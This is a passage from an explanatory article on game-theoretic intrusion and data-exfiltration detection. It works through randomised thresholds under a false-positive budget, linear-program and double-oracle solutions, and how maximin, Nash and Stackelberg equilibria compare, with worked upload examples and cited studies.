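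This example makes the rarity detector look better than it is, because the rarest uploads are also the most valuable to a thief. Suppose that 0.5% of benign events are 1 GB uploads at four in the morning, and that the detector counts these as a separate kind of event. It flags them first, uses the remaining 1% of its false-positive budget on 10 GB uploads and does not flag 5 GB uploads, so the thief's payoff rises to 5. The optimal detector ignores the hour, because a gigabyte stolen at night is worth no more than one stolen by day, so V stays at 3.

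### Drawing a threshold at random

The optimal detector looks as if it needs a separate coin toss for every kind of event. Dritsoula and colleagues give a recipe for producing the same inspection probabilities with ordinary thresholds. List the events from the lowest inspection probability to the highest, and give the threshold at each event a probability equal to the rise from the previous one. For the uploads, this means:

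- a threshold at 5 GB with probability 0.4, which flags 5 GB and 10 GB uploads;
- a threshold at 10 GB with probability 0.3;
- no inspection at all with probability 0.3.

The detector then inspects a 5 GB upload with probability 0.4 and a 10 GB upload with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, as required. The average false-positive rate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.3 × 1% = 1.5%.

The recipe yields thresholds on the reward because the inspection probability never falls as the reward rises. This leaves the defender far fewer detectors to consider. With four events, there are 16 ways to choose which events to flag, but only five are thresholds, counting the one that flags nothing. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible events, which allow 2^1,024 detectors but at most 1,025 thresholds. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that thresholds also suffice in their game, where a detected attacker keeps the reward.

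If a thief can send any amount, the defender has to spread the thresholds out. With thresholds only at 5 GB and 10 GB, a thief could send 4.99 GB without risk. By the formula for c(f), the threshold should be at or below t with probability 1 − V/t, for every t above V. With V = 3 and a maximum of 10 GB, the threshold is between 3 and 6 GB 50% of the time and between 6 and 10 GB 20% of the time, and the defender inspects nothing the remaining 30% of the time.

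Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, measured how much random thresholds help the defender, using ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. In one example, an attacker guesses passwords on a server and must decide how many to try per second. An attacker who knows a fixed threshold knows exactly how fast to go. Random thresholds reduced the defender's expected cost by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average, when the attacker knew the probabilities but not which threshold was drawn.

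On the curve for password guessing, the defender used the highest cut-off 54% of the time and a cut-off with a false-positive rate of almost 80% about 13.5% of the time. The attacker responded by cutting the intensity of the attack by more than half. This defender faced a penalty for each false alarm but had no false-positive budget. The second cut-off alone adds almost 11 percentage points to the average false-positive rate, so a defender with a budget of 1% could not use this strategy, and the savings might be different.

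Lisý and colleagues also proved that some games have no optimal solution with finitely many thresholds. This matters little in practice, because a finite set can come as close to the optimum as the defender likes, and they showed how to choose one. They found that even two thresholds can substantially reduce the defender's loss.

Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*, capped the expected number of false positives, as in the upload example. Their data covered 5,864 users who uploaded files to Google Drive over 12 weeks. Random thresholds were up to 30% more effective than fixed ones, and the optimal strategies let attackers steal a third to a half as much data as simple rules of thumb did.

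Their thief uploads stolen data repeatedly, but one version of their game reduces to the game with a single upload. In that version, the thief is an employee who stops uploading ordinary files and sends stolen data instead, and the defender draws the threshold only once. An amount that passes in one period therefore passes in every later period. Repetition multiplies all the rewards by the same factor, so the optimal inspection probabilities stay the same.

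### What an extra false alarm is worth

The equation Φ(V) = 0.03 − 0.005V also shows what the defender would gain from a larger budget. Lowering V by 1 GB raises the false-positive rate by 0.005, so each additional percentage point of budget lowers V by 2 GB, the same rate as in the earlier discussion of penalties. Economists would call this rate, 1/0.005 = 200 GB per unit of false-positive rate, the marginal value of the budget.

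In general, the marginal value is 1 divided by the sum of P(f)/R(f) over the events worth more than V. More events exceed V as it falls, so the sum grows and each further false alarm buys less:

| False-positive budget | Value V | Marginal value for a slightly larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 200 |
| 1.5% | 3 | 200 |
| 2% | 2 | 25 |
| 6% | 1 | about 1 |

The marginal value stays at 200 from a rate of 0.5% up to 2%, which is why no price on false alarms leads the defender to exactly 1.5%. The defender's total cost is V plus the price times the false-positive rate:

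| Detector | False-positive rate | Total at a price of 150 | Total at 200 | Total at 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 2 | 2% | 5.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| V = 3 | 1.5% | 5.25 | 6.00 | 6.75 |
| V = 5 | 0.5% | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.25 |

The defender chooses V = 2 just below 200 and V = 5 just above it. With 100,000 benign uploads a day, false alarms fall from 2,000 to 500 a day.

A tiny change in the defender's beliefs can cause the jump. If a false alarm is as bad as losing 0.001 GB, the jump occurs when about one event in 200,000 is an attack. A defender who thinks attacks are slightly more common than that should accept four times as many false alarms as one who thinks they are slightly rarer.

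Prices work better when benign events have a wide range of rewards. If uploads come in every size, the marginal value falls smoothly as the budget grows, so each budget has its own price. But to find that price, the defender has to know how the false-positive rate changes with V, and could then just as easily look up the V that fits the budget.

A cap on the average false-positive rate allows the threshold at 5 GB, which the optimal mixture uses 40% of the time. That threshold has a false-positive rate of 3%, so a cap on each detector's rate would rule it out and leave the thief a payoff of 5.

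Randomisation is still useful when the defender's losses include every inspection as well as stolen data. In Caulfield (2025), *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game*, a thief chooses a route out of a company network and how many periods to spread the transfer over, while the defender sets an alert threshold on each connection. In the solution to the main example, the defender chooses its thresholds at random, and the thief gets out about 1.1 of 20 units of data on average. The defender sets lower thresholds on connections with steadier traffic, where they catch more and cause fewer false alarms.

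Marginal values can also help a defender divide one budget between groups of users, as Durkota and colleagues do. Suppose a company has equal numbers of video editors and office staff. The office staff upload files as in the example, while 20% of the editors' uploads are 10 GB. A thief at an office computer expects a payoff of 10 if the defender inspects nothing, but only 4 if the false-positive rate for office staff is 1%. The same rate for editors lowers the payoff at an editor's computer only from 10 to 9.5, because the defender can then inspect only one in 20 of the editors' 10 GB uploads. A small budget should therefore go entirely to the office staff.

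This assumes that the thief uses a computer at random. A thief who could choose would choose an editor's computer, and the defender would have to hold the payoff to the same V in both groups.

### The linear program

If there are finitely many events, a computer can also solve the game as a linear program. The unknowns are V and one inspection probability for each event:

minimise V

subject to R(f) (1 − c(f)) ≤ V for every event f,

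Σ P(f) c(f) ≤ φ,

0 ≤ c(f) ≤ 1 for every event f.

The rewards and benign probabilities are fixed, so no constraint multiplies two unknowns, and the program is linear and quick to solve. The upload example has five unknowns, and a solver returns V = 3 with the probabilities found above. The solver also calculates the rate at which the optimum improves as each constraint is relaxed. This rate is 200 for the budget constraint, and the rates for the payoff constraints give the thief's equilibrium mixture of uploads.

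The closed-form solution is faster to compute, but the linear program can handle additional linear constraints. For example, the defender could limit how often any one user is inspected, which would spare an editor who sends a 10 GB file every day from frequent inspection. The linear program can include this limit, but the simple formula for c(f) would no longer apply.

If features are continuous, the defender first has to divide the event space into cells. With 100 steps per feature, two features give 10,000 cells and five features give 10 billion. Petrova and colleagues therefore used coarser grids as they added features, going from 1,000 steps for one feature to four steps per feature for five. Even so, the average running time rose from 0.1 seconds to more than half an hour, and the program for ten features did not finish within 24 hours.

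A coarse grid also weakens the detector. A large cell contains many benign events, so the false-positive budget lets the defender inspect it only occasionally, while the attacker picks the most rewarding event in it. To measure the loss, Petrova and colleagues compared the detectors with the closed-form solution on artificial data with visible attacks. With five features, the attacker gained over 15% more against the linear program's detector than against the closed-form one. Against a neural network trained on the same task, the attacker gained only about 6.5% more than against the closed-form detector, even with 20 features.

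### Why raw records mislead the program

The program requires the benign probability of every cell, and the obvious estimate is a count of past records. A cell with no records then gets probability zero, so inspecting it appears to cause no false positives, and the program always inspects it.

The exact method that Šilhavý considered unusable in practice makes the cells so small that each contains at most one benign record. The empty cells drop out of the program, which leaves one inspection probability per record. Each of the n records has a benign probability of 1/n. Solving this program gives the exact value of the game for that set of records. In Šilhavý's tests with up to five features, this took about a second at most.

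One of his games is simple enough to check by hand. The event is a single number between 0 and 10, which is also the reward, and there are ten benign records, the largest about 1.551. Each record accounts for 10% of the benign probability, so a budget of 1% lets the defender inspect 10% of the events that match the largest record. The defender inspects every event that matches no record. A thief who copies the largest record expects a reward of 0.9 × 1.551 = 1.396, the value Šilhavý reports.

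A new benign measurement with many decimal places will almost never match an old record exactly, so the false-positive rate is 1% on the records and close to 100% in use.

The closed-form detector with the same V does much less damage, because it inspects based on the reward, regardless of whether a record matches. Šilhavý drew the ten records from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. On new events from that distribution, the closed-form detector would have a false-positive rate of roughly 10%. This is still ten times the budget, because ten records provide very little information about how often large benign events occur.

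Collecting more records soon solves this problem for the closed form, which fits only one number, V. In the upload example, the false-positive rate estimated from 10,000 records would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points. The linear program fits a separate probability for every cell, so the number of records it needs grows with the number of cells.

Before solving the program, Petrova and colleagues smooth the records with kernel density estimation, which replaces each record with a small probability distribution centred on it. If these distributions are too narrow, the program overfits as before, but if they are too wide, they put benign probability in cells that users rarely visit, and the defender inspects those cells too seldom. Petrova and colleagues give this second effect as one reason their linear program did worse than the neural network when attacks were mixed with ordinary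 activity.

### Building the solution step by step

Šilhavý's method of growing a small game by adding best responses goes by the name of the double-oracle algorithm, because an oracle here means a procedure that finds a player's best response. It avoids a grid by adding only the detectors and attacks that turn out to matter. The upload example takes four rounds if the defender uses thresholds and the cap applies to the average false-positive rate:

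| Round | Detectors in the small game | Uploads in the small game | Thief's payoff in the solution | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag nothing | 10 GB | 10 | Threshold at 10 GB |
| 2 | Flag nothing; threshold at 10 GB | 10 GB | 0 | 5 GB upload |
| 3 | Flag nothing; threshold at 10 GB | 5 GB, 10 GB | 5 | Threshold at 5 GB |
| 4 | Flag nothing; thresholds at 5 GB and 10 GB | 5 GB, 10 GB | 3 | Nothing |

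In the fourth round, the defender reaches the mixture with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the thief's other options yield less than 3. The algorithm therefore stops without considering 1 GB or 2 GB uploads. In a large game, skipping options this way can save a lot of computation.

The best responses also give upper and lower limits on V, and the gap between them measures how far the search still has to go. In the second round, the defender always flags 10 GB uploads, and the thief's best response has a payoff of 5. The defender can therefore hold the thief to 5, so V is at most 5. The defender's best response to the thief gives a lower limit in the same way. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) proves that these limits also hold when players have infinitely many options. It also proves that the gap eventually falls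 below any tolerance, though it may widen from one round to the next.

The convergence proof requires payoffs to change continuously with the players' choices. Thresholds violate this condition because a thief who sends slightly more than the cut-off loses everything. Adam and colleagues replaced a similar jump with a gradual transition from defeat to victory in a game about dividing armies between battlefields, where the larger army normally wins outright. Šilhavý kept the jumps, so he had no guarantee that his algorithm would converge and had to test it experimentally.

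He tried three kinds of detector. Decision trees classify an event through a series of questions about one feature at a time, and support vector machines draw a boundary with as wide a margin as possible between benign events and attacks. The third kind was small neural networks. The reward either grew steadily with each feature or had one or two peaks, and the budget was 1%. He solved the exact program for one to five features but ran the double-oracle algorithm only for one to three. The table shows the thief's payoff in the run that came closest to the exact value for each kind of detector:

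| Game | Exact value | Decision trees | Support vector machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reward, 2 features | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| One peak, 2 features | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.32 | 6.84 |
| Two peaks, 2 features | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 4.60 |
| Steady reward, 3 features | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 3.54 |
| Two peaks, 3 features | 0.87 | 8.69 | 0.87 | 8.61 |

Decision trees did badly in the last game because the benign events lay along a diagonal, which a tree can only approximate with many small steps. Deeper trees might have done better, but those runs did not finish within 24 hours. In some early runs with neural networks, training produced a network that caught every attack but also flagged many benign events. The defender could use it only rarely without exceeding the budget, and the algorithm stopped because it could find no detector that caught more.

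Šilhavý's algorithm was also more reliable when both players added their best responses at the same time than when they took turns. In the game with two peaks and two features, it reached the exact value of 0.92 after 104 rounds with simultaneous responses, but stopped at 5.0 after eight rounds when the players took turns. The attacks lay on both sides of the benign events. A defender who took turns responded only to the newest attack and so kept adding detectors that covered one side, while responding to the attacker's whole mixture produced detectors that covered both. Taking turns saved about a third of the time in an easier game, but Šilhavý used simultaneous responses for his other experiments because they were more reliable.

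Finding the attacker's best response usually took most of the running time. The search began from a grid of candidate events, and a grid with 100 steps for each of five features would have needed about 200 GB of memory. A faster but less thorough search may miss the attacker's best event, which would make the detector look safer than it is.

This happened in the game with ten benign records. One decision tree left a gap about 0.00001 wide through which an event worth 1.551 could pass. The search missed the gap, and the algorithm stopped at a payoff of 1.05, although no detector within the budget can keep the thief's payoff below 1.40. Šilhavý solved this by adding the benign records to the candidate events. But one run with support vector machines still ended at 0.75 in a game whose exact value is 0.87, so the search had probably missed something there too, which an attacker with more time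 and a copy of the detector might find.

The closed form already gives the value of these games, so the main reason to train detectors this way is that they might work better on new events. Šilhavý's experiments did not test this, and he left tests on separate benign data for future work. He measured how close the payoff came to the exact value for the recorded events, and a mixture of detectors can match that value by fitting those events as tightly as the linear program does. The mixtures were also unwieldy, often containing tens or hundreds of detectors, while the closed form needs only the reward function and V.

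## Maximin, Nash and Stackelberg solutions

The optimal detector holds the thief to V however the thief chooses an upload. Game theorists have three standard definitions of a solution to such a contest, and the definitions differ in what each player knows when choosing. Let a be the attacker's mixed strategy, which sends event f with probability a(f). Against a detector c, the attacker's expected payoff is

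u(c, a) = Σ a(f) (1 − c(f)) R(f).

### What each player knows

A maximin solution for the defender is a detector within the budget whose worst-case payoff is as high as possible. The defender's payoff is −u, so this is a detector with the lowest exploitability. It suits a defender who knows what attackers want but not how they will choose. The attacker also has a maximin solution, the mixture with the highest guaranteed payoff against any detector within the budget.

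A Nash equilibrium is a pair (c*, a*) for which

u(c*, a) ≤ u(c*, a*) ≤ u(c, a*)

for every mixture a and every detector c within the budget. The first inequality means that the attacker cannot gain by switching, and the second means the same for the defender. This describes players who choose without seeing each other's choice, such as a thief who breaks into a company once and knows nothing about its monitoring.

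In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to c, and the attacker sees c and chooses a best response. If several responses are equally good, theorists usually assume the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. Lisý and colleagues think the Stackelberg model fits publicly known detectors, because an attacker can run a copy and test attacks on it.

Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used Stackelberg games to schedule checkpoints and flights, assuming that terrorists watch before they strike. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, question whether this always holds, because watching takes resources and some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to see. But an attacker who cannot watch has to work out the defender's strategy from the defender's goals, and they consider it less realistic to assume that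 an attacker can do this.

Petrova and colleagues describe the solution of their game as maximin or Stackelberg. The two lead to the same calculation when the game is zero-sum, because an attacker who sees the defender's strategy c and best responds inflicts the worst case on the defender. Ties between the attacker's best responses don't matter, since they all give the defender the same payoff.

### Why all three give the same payoff

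Nash equilibrium takes a longer argument. Suppose that the attacker had to commit to a mixture first and the defender could respond to it. Moving first cannot help the attacker, so

max over a of min over c of u(c, a) ≤ min over c of max over a of u(c, a) = V.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this inequality is an equality under two conditions, both of which the upload game meets. Each player must choose from a convex set, meaning that the average of any two permitted choices is also permitted, and the payoff must be linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed. The defender's set is convex because the average of two detectors within the budget is also within it. The budget does not stop the theorem from applying, because it restricts only the defender and does not depend on what the attacker does.

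In any Nash equilibrium, the attacker best responds to a detector within the budget and so gets at least V. The defender best responds to the attacker's mixture, so the attacker gets at most the left side of the inequality, which also equals V. The attacker's payoff is therefore exactly V. Korzhyk and colleagues add that equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are interchangeable, so any equilibrium detector forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium mixture of attacks.

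The defender in this game does not need to know whether the thief has read the detector's settings. If the defender inspects 40% of 5 GB uploads and 70% of 10 GB uploads, the thief's expected payoff is 3 whether the thief has read these rates or guessed them correctly.

If the set of detectors is not convex, the order of moves can matter. Suppose the budget is 2% and the defender has to use one fixed rule, which flags either all uploads of a given size or none. The budget allows the defender to flag 10 GB uploads or 5 GB uploads, but not both. A thief who sees the rule gets a payoff of at least 5. A thief who has to commit first can guarantee only 3.33, by sending 5 GB two thirds of the time and 10 GB otherwise. If the defender may choose between the two rules at random, flagging 10 GB uploads two thirds of the time and 5 GB uploads otherwise, the payoff is 3.33 whoever moves first.

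### The thief's side of the equilibrium

A thief who always sends the same size cannot be part of an equilibrium when the budget is 1.5%. The defender would concentrate inspections on that size, and the thief would want to switch:

| Thief always sends | Defender's best response | Thief's payoff | Payoff from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | Inspect 1.7% of 1 GB uploads | 0.98 | 10, with 10 GB |
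| 2 GB | Inspect 21% of 2 GB uploads | 1.57 | 10, with 10 GB |
| 5 GB | Inspect 75% of 5 GB uploads | 1.25 | 10, with 10 GB |
| 10 GB | Inspect all 10 GB uploads | 0 | At least 3.75, with 5 GB |

The one exception is when the defender may use only fixed rules that each stay within the 1.5% false-positive budget. Flagging 10 GB uploads while the thief sends 5 GB is then stable, because flagging 5 GB uploads would exceed the budget.

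The equilibrium mixture has to leave the defender with no reason to move inspections from one size to another. Inspecting a slightly larger share ε of event f uses P(f)ε of the budget and takes a(f)R(f)ε from the thief. The gain per unit of budget is therefore a(f)R(f)/P(f). If it differed between two events that the defender inspects with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the defender would move inspections to the event with the higher figure. So it must equal the same number λ for all such events, which gives

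a(f) = λ P(f)/R(f).

P(f)/R(f) is 0.02/5 = 0.004 for 5 GB uploads and 0.01/10 = 0.001 for 10 GB uploads. The thief never sends smaller files, because they are worth less than 3. The probability of each upload size is λ times its ratio, and the two probabilities must sum to 1, so λ is 200 and the thief sends 5 GB with probability 0.8 and 10 GB with probability 0.2. λ is also the marginal value of the false-positive budget.

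Without inspections, this thief would take 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 GB on average. With a false-positive budget of 1.5%, the defender can recover at most 200 × 0.015 = 3 GB of this on average, however it divides the budget, so the thief is guaranteed an average of 3 GB. A thief who sent the two sizes equally often would be guaranteed an average of only 1.875 GB, because the defender would inspect every 10 GB upload and a quarter of the 5 GB ones.

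The attacker's mixture puts more probability on events that are common in benign behaviour, because attacks are harder to pick out there, and less on valuable events, because the defender gains more by stopping them. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, where a detected attacker keeps the reward and pays a fixed penalty, the corresponding probabilities are proportional to P(f) alone.

The defender cannot choose the right detector from the thief's mixture alone. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.02 = 40 for 5 GB uploads and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for 10 GB uploads, so the Neyman–Pearson test would use the whole budget on 5 GB uploads. It would catch 60% of thefts, compared with 46% for the optimal detector, but the thief could then send 10 GB without risk. If the defender instead minimizes the gigabytes stolen, every division of the budget between the two sizes does equally well against the mixture.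 Training on simulated equilibrium attacks could therefore produce any of these detectors, but only the one that inspects 40% of 5 GB uploads and 70% of 10 GB uploads leaves the thief with no better option than the mixture.

### When the thief can send any amount

Von Neumann's theorem covers finitely many events. Later versions allow infinitely many but require further conditions, such as continuous payoffs. A fixed threshold makes the payoff discontinuous, and Šilhavý points out that an equilibrium may then not exist. For example, if the defender flags every upload of 5 GB or more, the thief does better with 4.99 GB than with 4.9 GB, and better still with 4.999 GB. The thief's payoff can get arbitrarily close to 5 but never reach it, so the thief has no best response.

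Inspection probabilities avoid this difficulty when the defender sees the attacker's event, and a direct check can replace the general theorem. Let the attacker choose among events worth more than V, with probabilities λP(f)/R(f) as before. (For continuous events, P and a are densities and the sums become integrals.) Let B be the share of benign events worth more than V. The reward cancels out of the payoff, which leaves

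u(c, a) = λ (B − the share of benign events that are worth more than V and that c flags) ≥ λ (B − φ).

The optimal detector uses the whole budget, so

φ = Σ P(f) (1 − V/R(f)) = B − V/λ,

where the sum covers events worth more than V. Substituting this into the inequality gives u(c, a) ≥ V. The attacker's mixture therefore guarantees V, the optimal detector allows no more than V, and together they form a Nash equilibrium. In the upload example, B is 3%, and 200 × (0.03 − 0.015) = 3. The argument works for any positive budget that is too small to reduce V to 0.

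### Seeing the draw

The guarantee fails if the thief sees the outcome of the draw. Suppose that the defender draws the optimal random threshold each morning, with probabilities of 0.4 for 5 GB, 0.3 for 10 GB and 0.3 for no inspections. A thief who learns the day's threshold sends 2 GB, 5 GB or 10 GB accordingly and gets on average

0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.3.

A thief who can wait for a day without inspections gets 10. This is worse for the defender than a fixed threshold at 10 GB, which limits the thief to 5.

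The thief might learn the threshold by sending a harmless 5 GB file in the morning and seeing whether anyone investigates. Drawing a new threshold for each upload would defeat this test, because the thief could learn nothing about the next threshold from what happened to the last upload.

A defender who has to keep the same threshold all day and expects leaks should choose a different mixture. Using the 10 GB threshold three quarters of the time and the 5 GB threshold otherwise also has an average false-positive rate of 1.5%:

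| Thresholds | Thief knows only the probabilities | Thief sees each draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 GB | 5 | 5 |
| 5 GB (40%), 10 GB (30%), none (30%) | 3 | 5.3 |
| 5 GB (25%), 10 GB (75%) | 3.75 | 4.25 |

The last mixture beats the fixed threshold even when the thief sees every draw, because it uses the half a percentage point of budget that the fixed threshold leaves unused. It beats the second mixture if the thief sees the draw more than about 42% of the time.

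*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, a technical report by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026), studies a more complicated game under three assumptions about what the attacker observes. The attacker picks routes through a network of corridors or links to one or more targets. The defender places sensors on the network, subject to limits on cost, computing capacity and the probability that at least one sensor raises a false alarm. The attacker may see nothing, the sensors in place, or only the probabilities with which the defender chooses among arrangements.

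In their simplest example, two separate routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. Each undetected attack gives the intruder 3 and the defender −1, while each detected attack gives them −1 and 1. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the intruder avoids the sensor and the defender wants to move it to whichever route the intruder uses. If the intruder sees the sensor, the best attack uses only the other route, which gives the intruder 3 and the defender −1. If the defender places the sensor by a hidden coin toss, attacking either route gives the intruder 1 on average, so the intruder attacks both. The intruder's expected payoff falls to 2 and the defender's rises to 0.

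Lin and colleagues show that randomising over arrangements cannot help the defender if the intruder sees each one before attacking, because the average result over several arrangements is never better than the result of the best one. In the upload table, a visible mixture did beat the best fixed threshold. The results differ because Lin and colleagues apply the false-alarm limit to every arrangement the defender might draw, so the defender cannot offset more false alarms in one arrangement with fewer in another.

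They also prove that the Nash and Stackelberg payoffs coincide when the defender's payoff is a fixed negative multiple of the intruder's and the draw stays hidden. This extends the zero-sum result to players who measure the same stakes on different scales.

An intruder who must pass several sensors needs to know which ones are active together, as well as how often each is active. Suppose a route has two stages, each with a left and a right corridor, and the defender tosses a coin to monitor either both left corridors or both right ones. An intruder who stays on one side gets through half the time, and one who changes sides never does. If the defender tossed a separate coin for each stage, each corridor would still be monitored half the time, but an intruder would get through a quarter of the time on any route.

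Finding the best route is easy when the intruder sees the sensors but NP-hard when the intruder knows only the probability of each sensor arrangement. Lin and colleagues tested this on simulated networks with at most eight junctions. They found the best route against each possible arrangement, then checked whether any of those routes was also best against the mixture. One was in only 54% of cases. Adding routes suggested by average sensor strength raised the figure to 99%, so the defender should not rely on the problem's difficulty for protection.

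### When commitment pays

Committing first can be valuable when one player's gain is not the other's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, because it gives a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower responds with c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between c and d and, by the usual convention, plays d, so the leader gets 2.5. If the leader made b very slightly more likely, the follower would strictly prefer d, and the leader's payoff would fall only slightly.

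Under this convention, a leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, since the leader could always commit to the equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues found a broad class of games in which a defender's Stackelberg strategies are also Nash strategies, even when the game is not zero-sum. In these games, the defender assigns guards to targets, the attacker strikes one target, and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. The defender can therefore use a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker can observe it. This does not hold in general if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

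The 2014 game by Lisý and colleagues, which is built on an ROC curve, does not belong to this class. The defender chooses a threshold on the curve, and the attacker chooses the attack's strength. A stronger attack is worth more to the attacker but evades fewer thresholds, and a detected attacker is penalized. The defender incurs losses from false positives, from missed attacks by attackers who do not adapt, and from undetected attacks by the strategic attacker.

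Penalizing false positives would not by itself make the Nash and Stackelberg payoffs differ, but penalizing the attacker can. This penalty lowers the attacker's payoff without raising the defender's, and whether it applies depends on both players' choices.

### Infinitely many thresholds

Lisý and colleagues used one such game to prove that the defender's best strategy may need infinitely many thresholds. Attack strength t runs from 0 to 1. The attacker gets 1 + t if an attack of strength t succeeds, −1 if the defender detects it, and 0 if he does not attack. With a threshold t between 0 and 1/2, the defender loses 1 − t to false positives and detects every attacker who does not adapt. Above 1/2, the total loss from false positives and missed attacks rises, so it is lowest at 1/2. The defender loses 2 if a strategic attack goes undetected, so it prefers to deter such attacks.

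The attacker does not attack if, for every t, the threshold is at or below t with probability at least (1 + t)/(2 + t). This bound is 1/2 at t = 0 and 3/5 at t = 1/2. The defender therefore sets the threshold to 0, which flags everything, with probability 50% and to 1/2 with probability 40%. The remaining 10% must be spread over all the values in between. If the defender left a gap between two thresholds, the lower one would need enough probability to deter the strongest attack in the gap. Adding a threshold inside the gap would let the defender use the lower one less often and reduce false positives, so no finite set of thresholds is optimal.

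In this game, mixing only the thresholds 0 and 1/2 deters the attacker at an expected cost of 0.80, compared with 1 for always using the threshold 0. More thresholds reduce the expected cost only slightly, to 0.789 when 1/4 is added and to 0.777 with the full continuous mixture.

### Repairing an ROC curve

An ROC curve sometimes dips below the straight line between two of its points. The usual fix, which follows the reasoning behind Axelsson's randomised baseline, is to replace the thresholds in the dip with a random choice between the two end points. This fix is sound if attackers do not react to the change.

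Suppose that 10% of past thefts in the upload example were 10 GB, 50% were 5 GB and the rest were smaller. A threshold at 10 GB has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 10% of past thefts. Using the 5 GB threshold a third of the time and inspecting nothing otherwise has the same false-positive rate but catches 20%, so the repair would discard the 10 GB threshold. But a thief who knows the defender's strategy gets 5 GB against the 10 GB threshold and an average of 6.67 GB against the mixture, because a 10 GB upload gets through two thirds of the time.

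Lisý and colleagues kept the sags in their curves because a threshold affects which attack a rational attacker chooses, and the random mixture that would remove a sag gives the attacker a different incentive. Their objection applies to this repair and not to random thresholds in general, which have to be chosen with the attacker's response in mind.

### Savings in the 2014 experiments

Lisý and colleagues computed both equilibria for 34 ROC curves, usually with a choice of 11 thresholds. Their average saving of 15% over the best fixed threshold belongs to the Stackelberg solution, and the Nash equilibrium saves less:

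| Solution | Average saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 15% | 5% to 20% |
| Nash | 9% | 0.5% to 14% |

In the Stackelberg solutions that Lisý and colleagues show in detail, the attacker chooses the strongest attack that passes even the lowest threshold in the defender's mixture. The low thresholds then raise false alarms without catching this attacker, and serve only to discourage stronger attacks. A defender who had not committed to them would want to drop them once the attacker had chosen a weak attack. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker anticipates this and also randomises, which Lisý and colleagues identify as the main reason the defender loses more than in the Stackelberg solution.

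A defender therefore gets the larger saving only if attackers know the low thresholds and believe the defender will keep using them. The savings also depend on figures the researchers chose, including a cost of 15 for false positives, a penalty of 2 for a detected attacker and a maximum reward of 10. In a separate test with two thresholds, raising the penalty to 5 stopped the attacker altogether if the defender used the lower threshold often enough.

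The 34 curves all came from the same system, and the attackers were simulated. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues' 2017 study of Google Drive uploads also used simulated attackers, but it is more relevant to a defender with a false-positive budget.

Two later papers criticise the 2014 approach for starting from a finished ROC curve. Dritsoula and colleagues object that the curve hides the individual features. Petrova and colleagues consider training a detector without regard to the attacker, then choosing its thresholds strategically, suboptimal. If a detector ranks rare 1 GB night-time uploads as more anomalous than 5 GB ones, randomising the threshold will not correct that order.

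## Attackers whose gain differs from the defender's loss, or is unknown

The maximin, Nash and Stackelberg solutions agree in the upload game because every gigabyte the thief gains is a gigabyte the company loses. A real attacker's gain seldom equals the defender's loss. For example, a thief may sell a customer list for much less than its theft costs the company. Dritsoula and colleagues argue that classifiers designed for the zero-sum case are too pessimistic and so perform worse than they could.

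### When the reward measures harm

The defender can answer part of this objection by defining R(f) as the harm the company suffers if event f passes. The optimal detector ensures that (1 − c(f)) R(f) ≤ V for every event. This bound does not depend on what the attacker wants, so the expected harm is at most V whichever event a thief picks. In the upload example, with a false-positive budget of 1.5%, the expected harm is at most 3 GB.

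Pessimism still has a price if the defender knows something about the thief. Suppose that 5 GB uploads contain a design archive. Its theft would cost the company 5, but a particular thief could sell it for 8 and values all other uploads by their size. The table gives the company's expected harm under three detectors that each use the whole budget:

| Detector | 5 GB inspected | 10 GB inspected | Thief wants only the archive | Thief values the archive at 8 | Thief values every upload by size |
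|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on harm | 40% | 70% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tuned to a thief who values the archive at 8 | 46% | 58% | 2.70 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| Tuned to a thief who wants only the archive | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 10 | 10 |

Against the thief who values the archive at 8, the company loses 0.3 GB more with the harm-based detector than with the tuned one. If the defender is wrong about the thief, the company loses 1.2 GB more with the tuned detector than with the harm-based one. The third detector does best if the defender is right about the thief and by far the worst if not.

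Tuning also makes ties important. If the defender inspected 46.4% of 5 GB uploads and 57.1% of 10 GB uploads, the thief who values the archive at 8 would expect to gain 4.29 from either. The company would lose 2.68 if the thief chose the archive and 4.29 if the thief chose the 10 GB upload. The usual Stackelberg convention is to assume that the thief makes the choice that is better for the defender. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) assumes the worse one. In its model, the defender trains a classifier, the attacker observes it and best responds, and any tie is broken against the defender. This is less pessimistic than the zero-sum assumption, because the attacker still pursues its own aims. A defender who plans this way avoids the tie, as the detector that inspects 46% and 58% does.

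### When the reward is a guess

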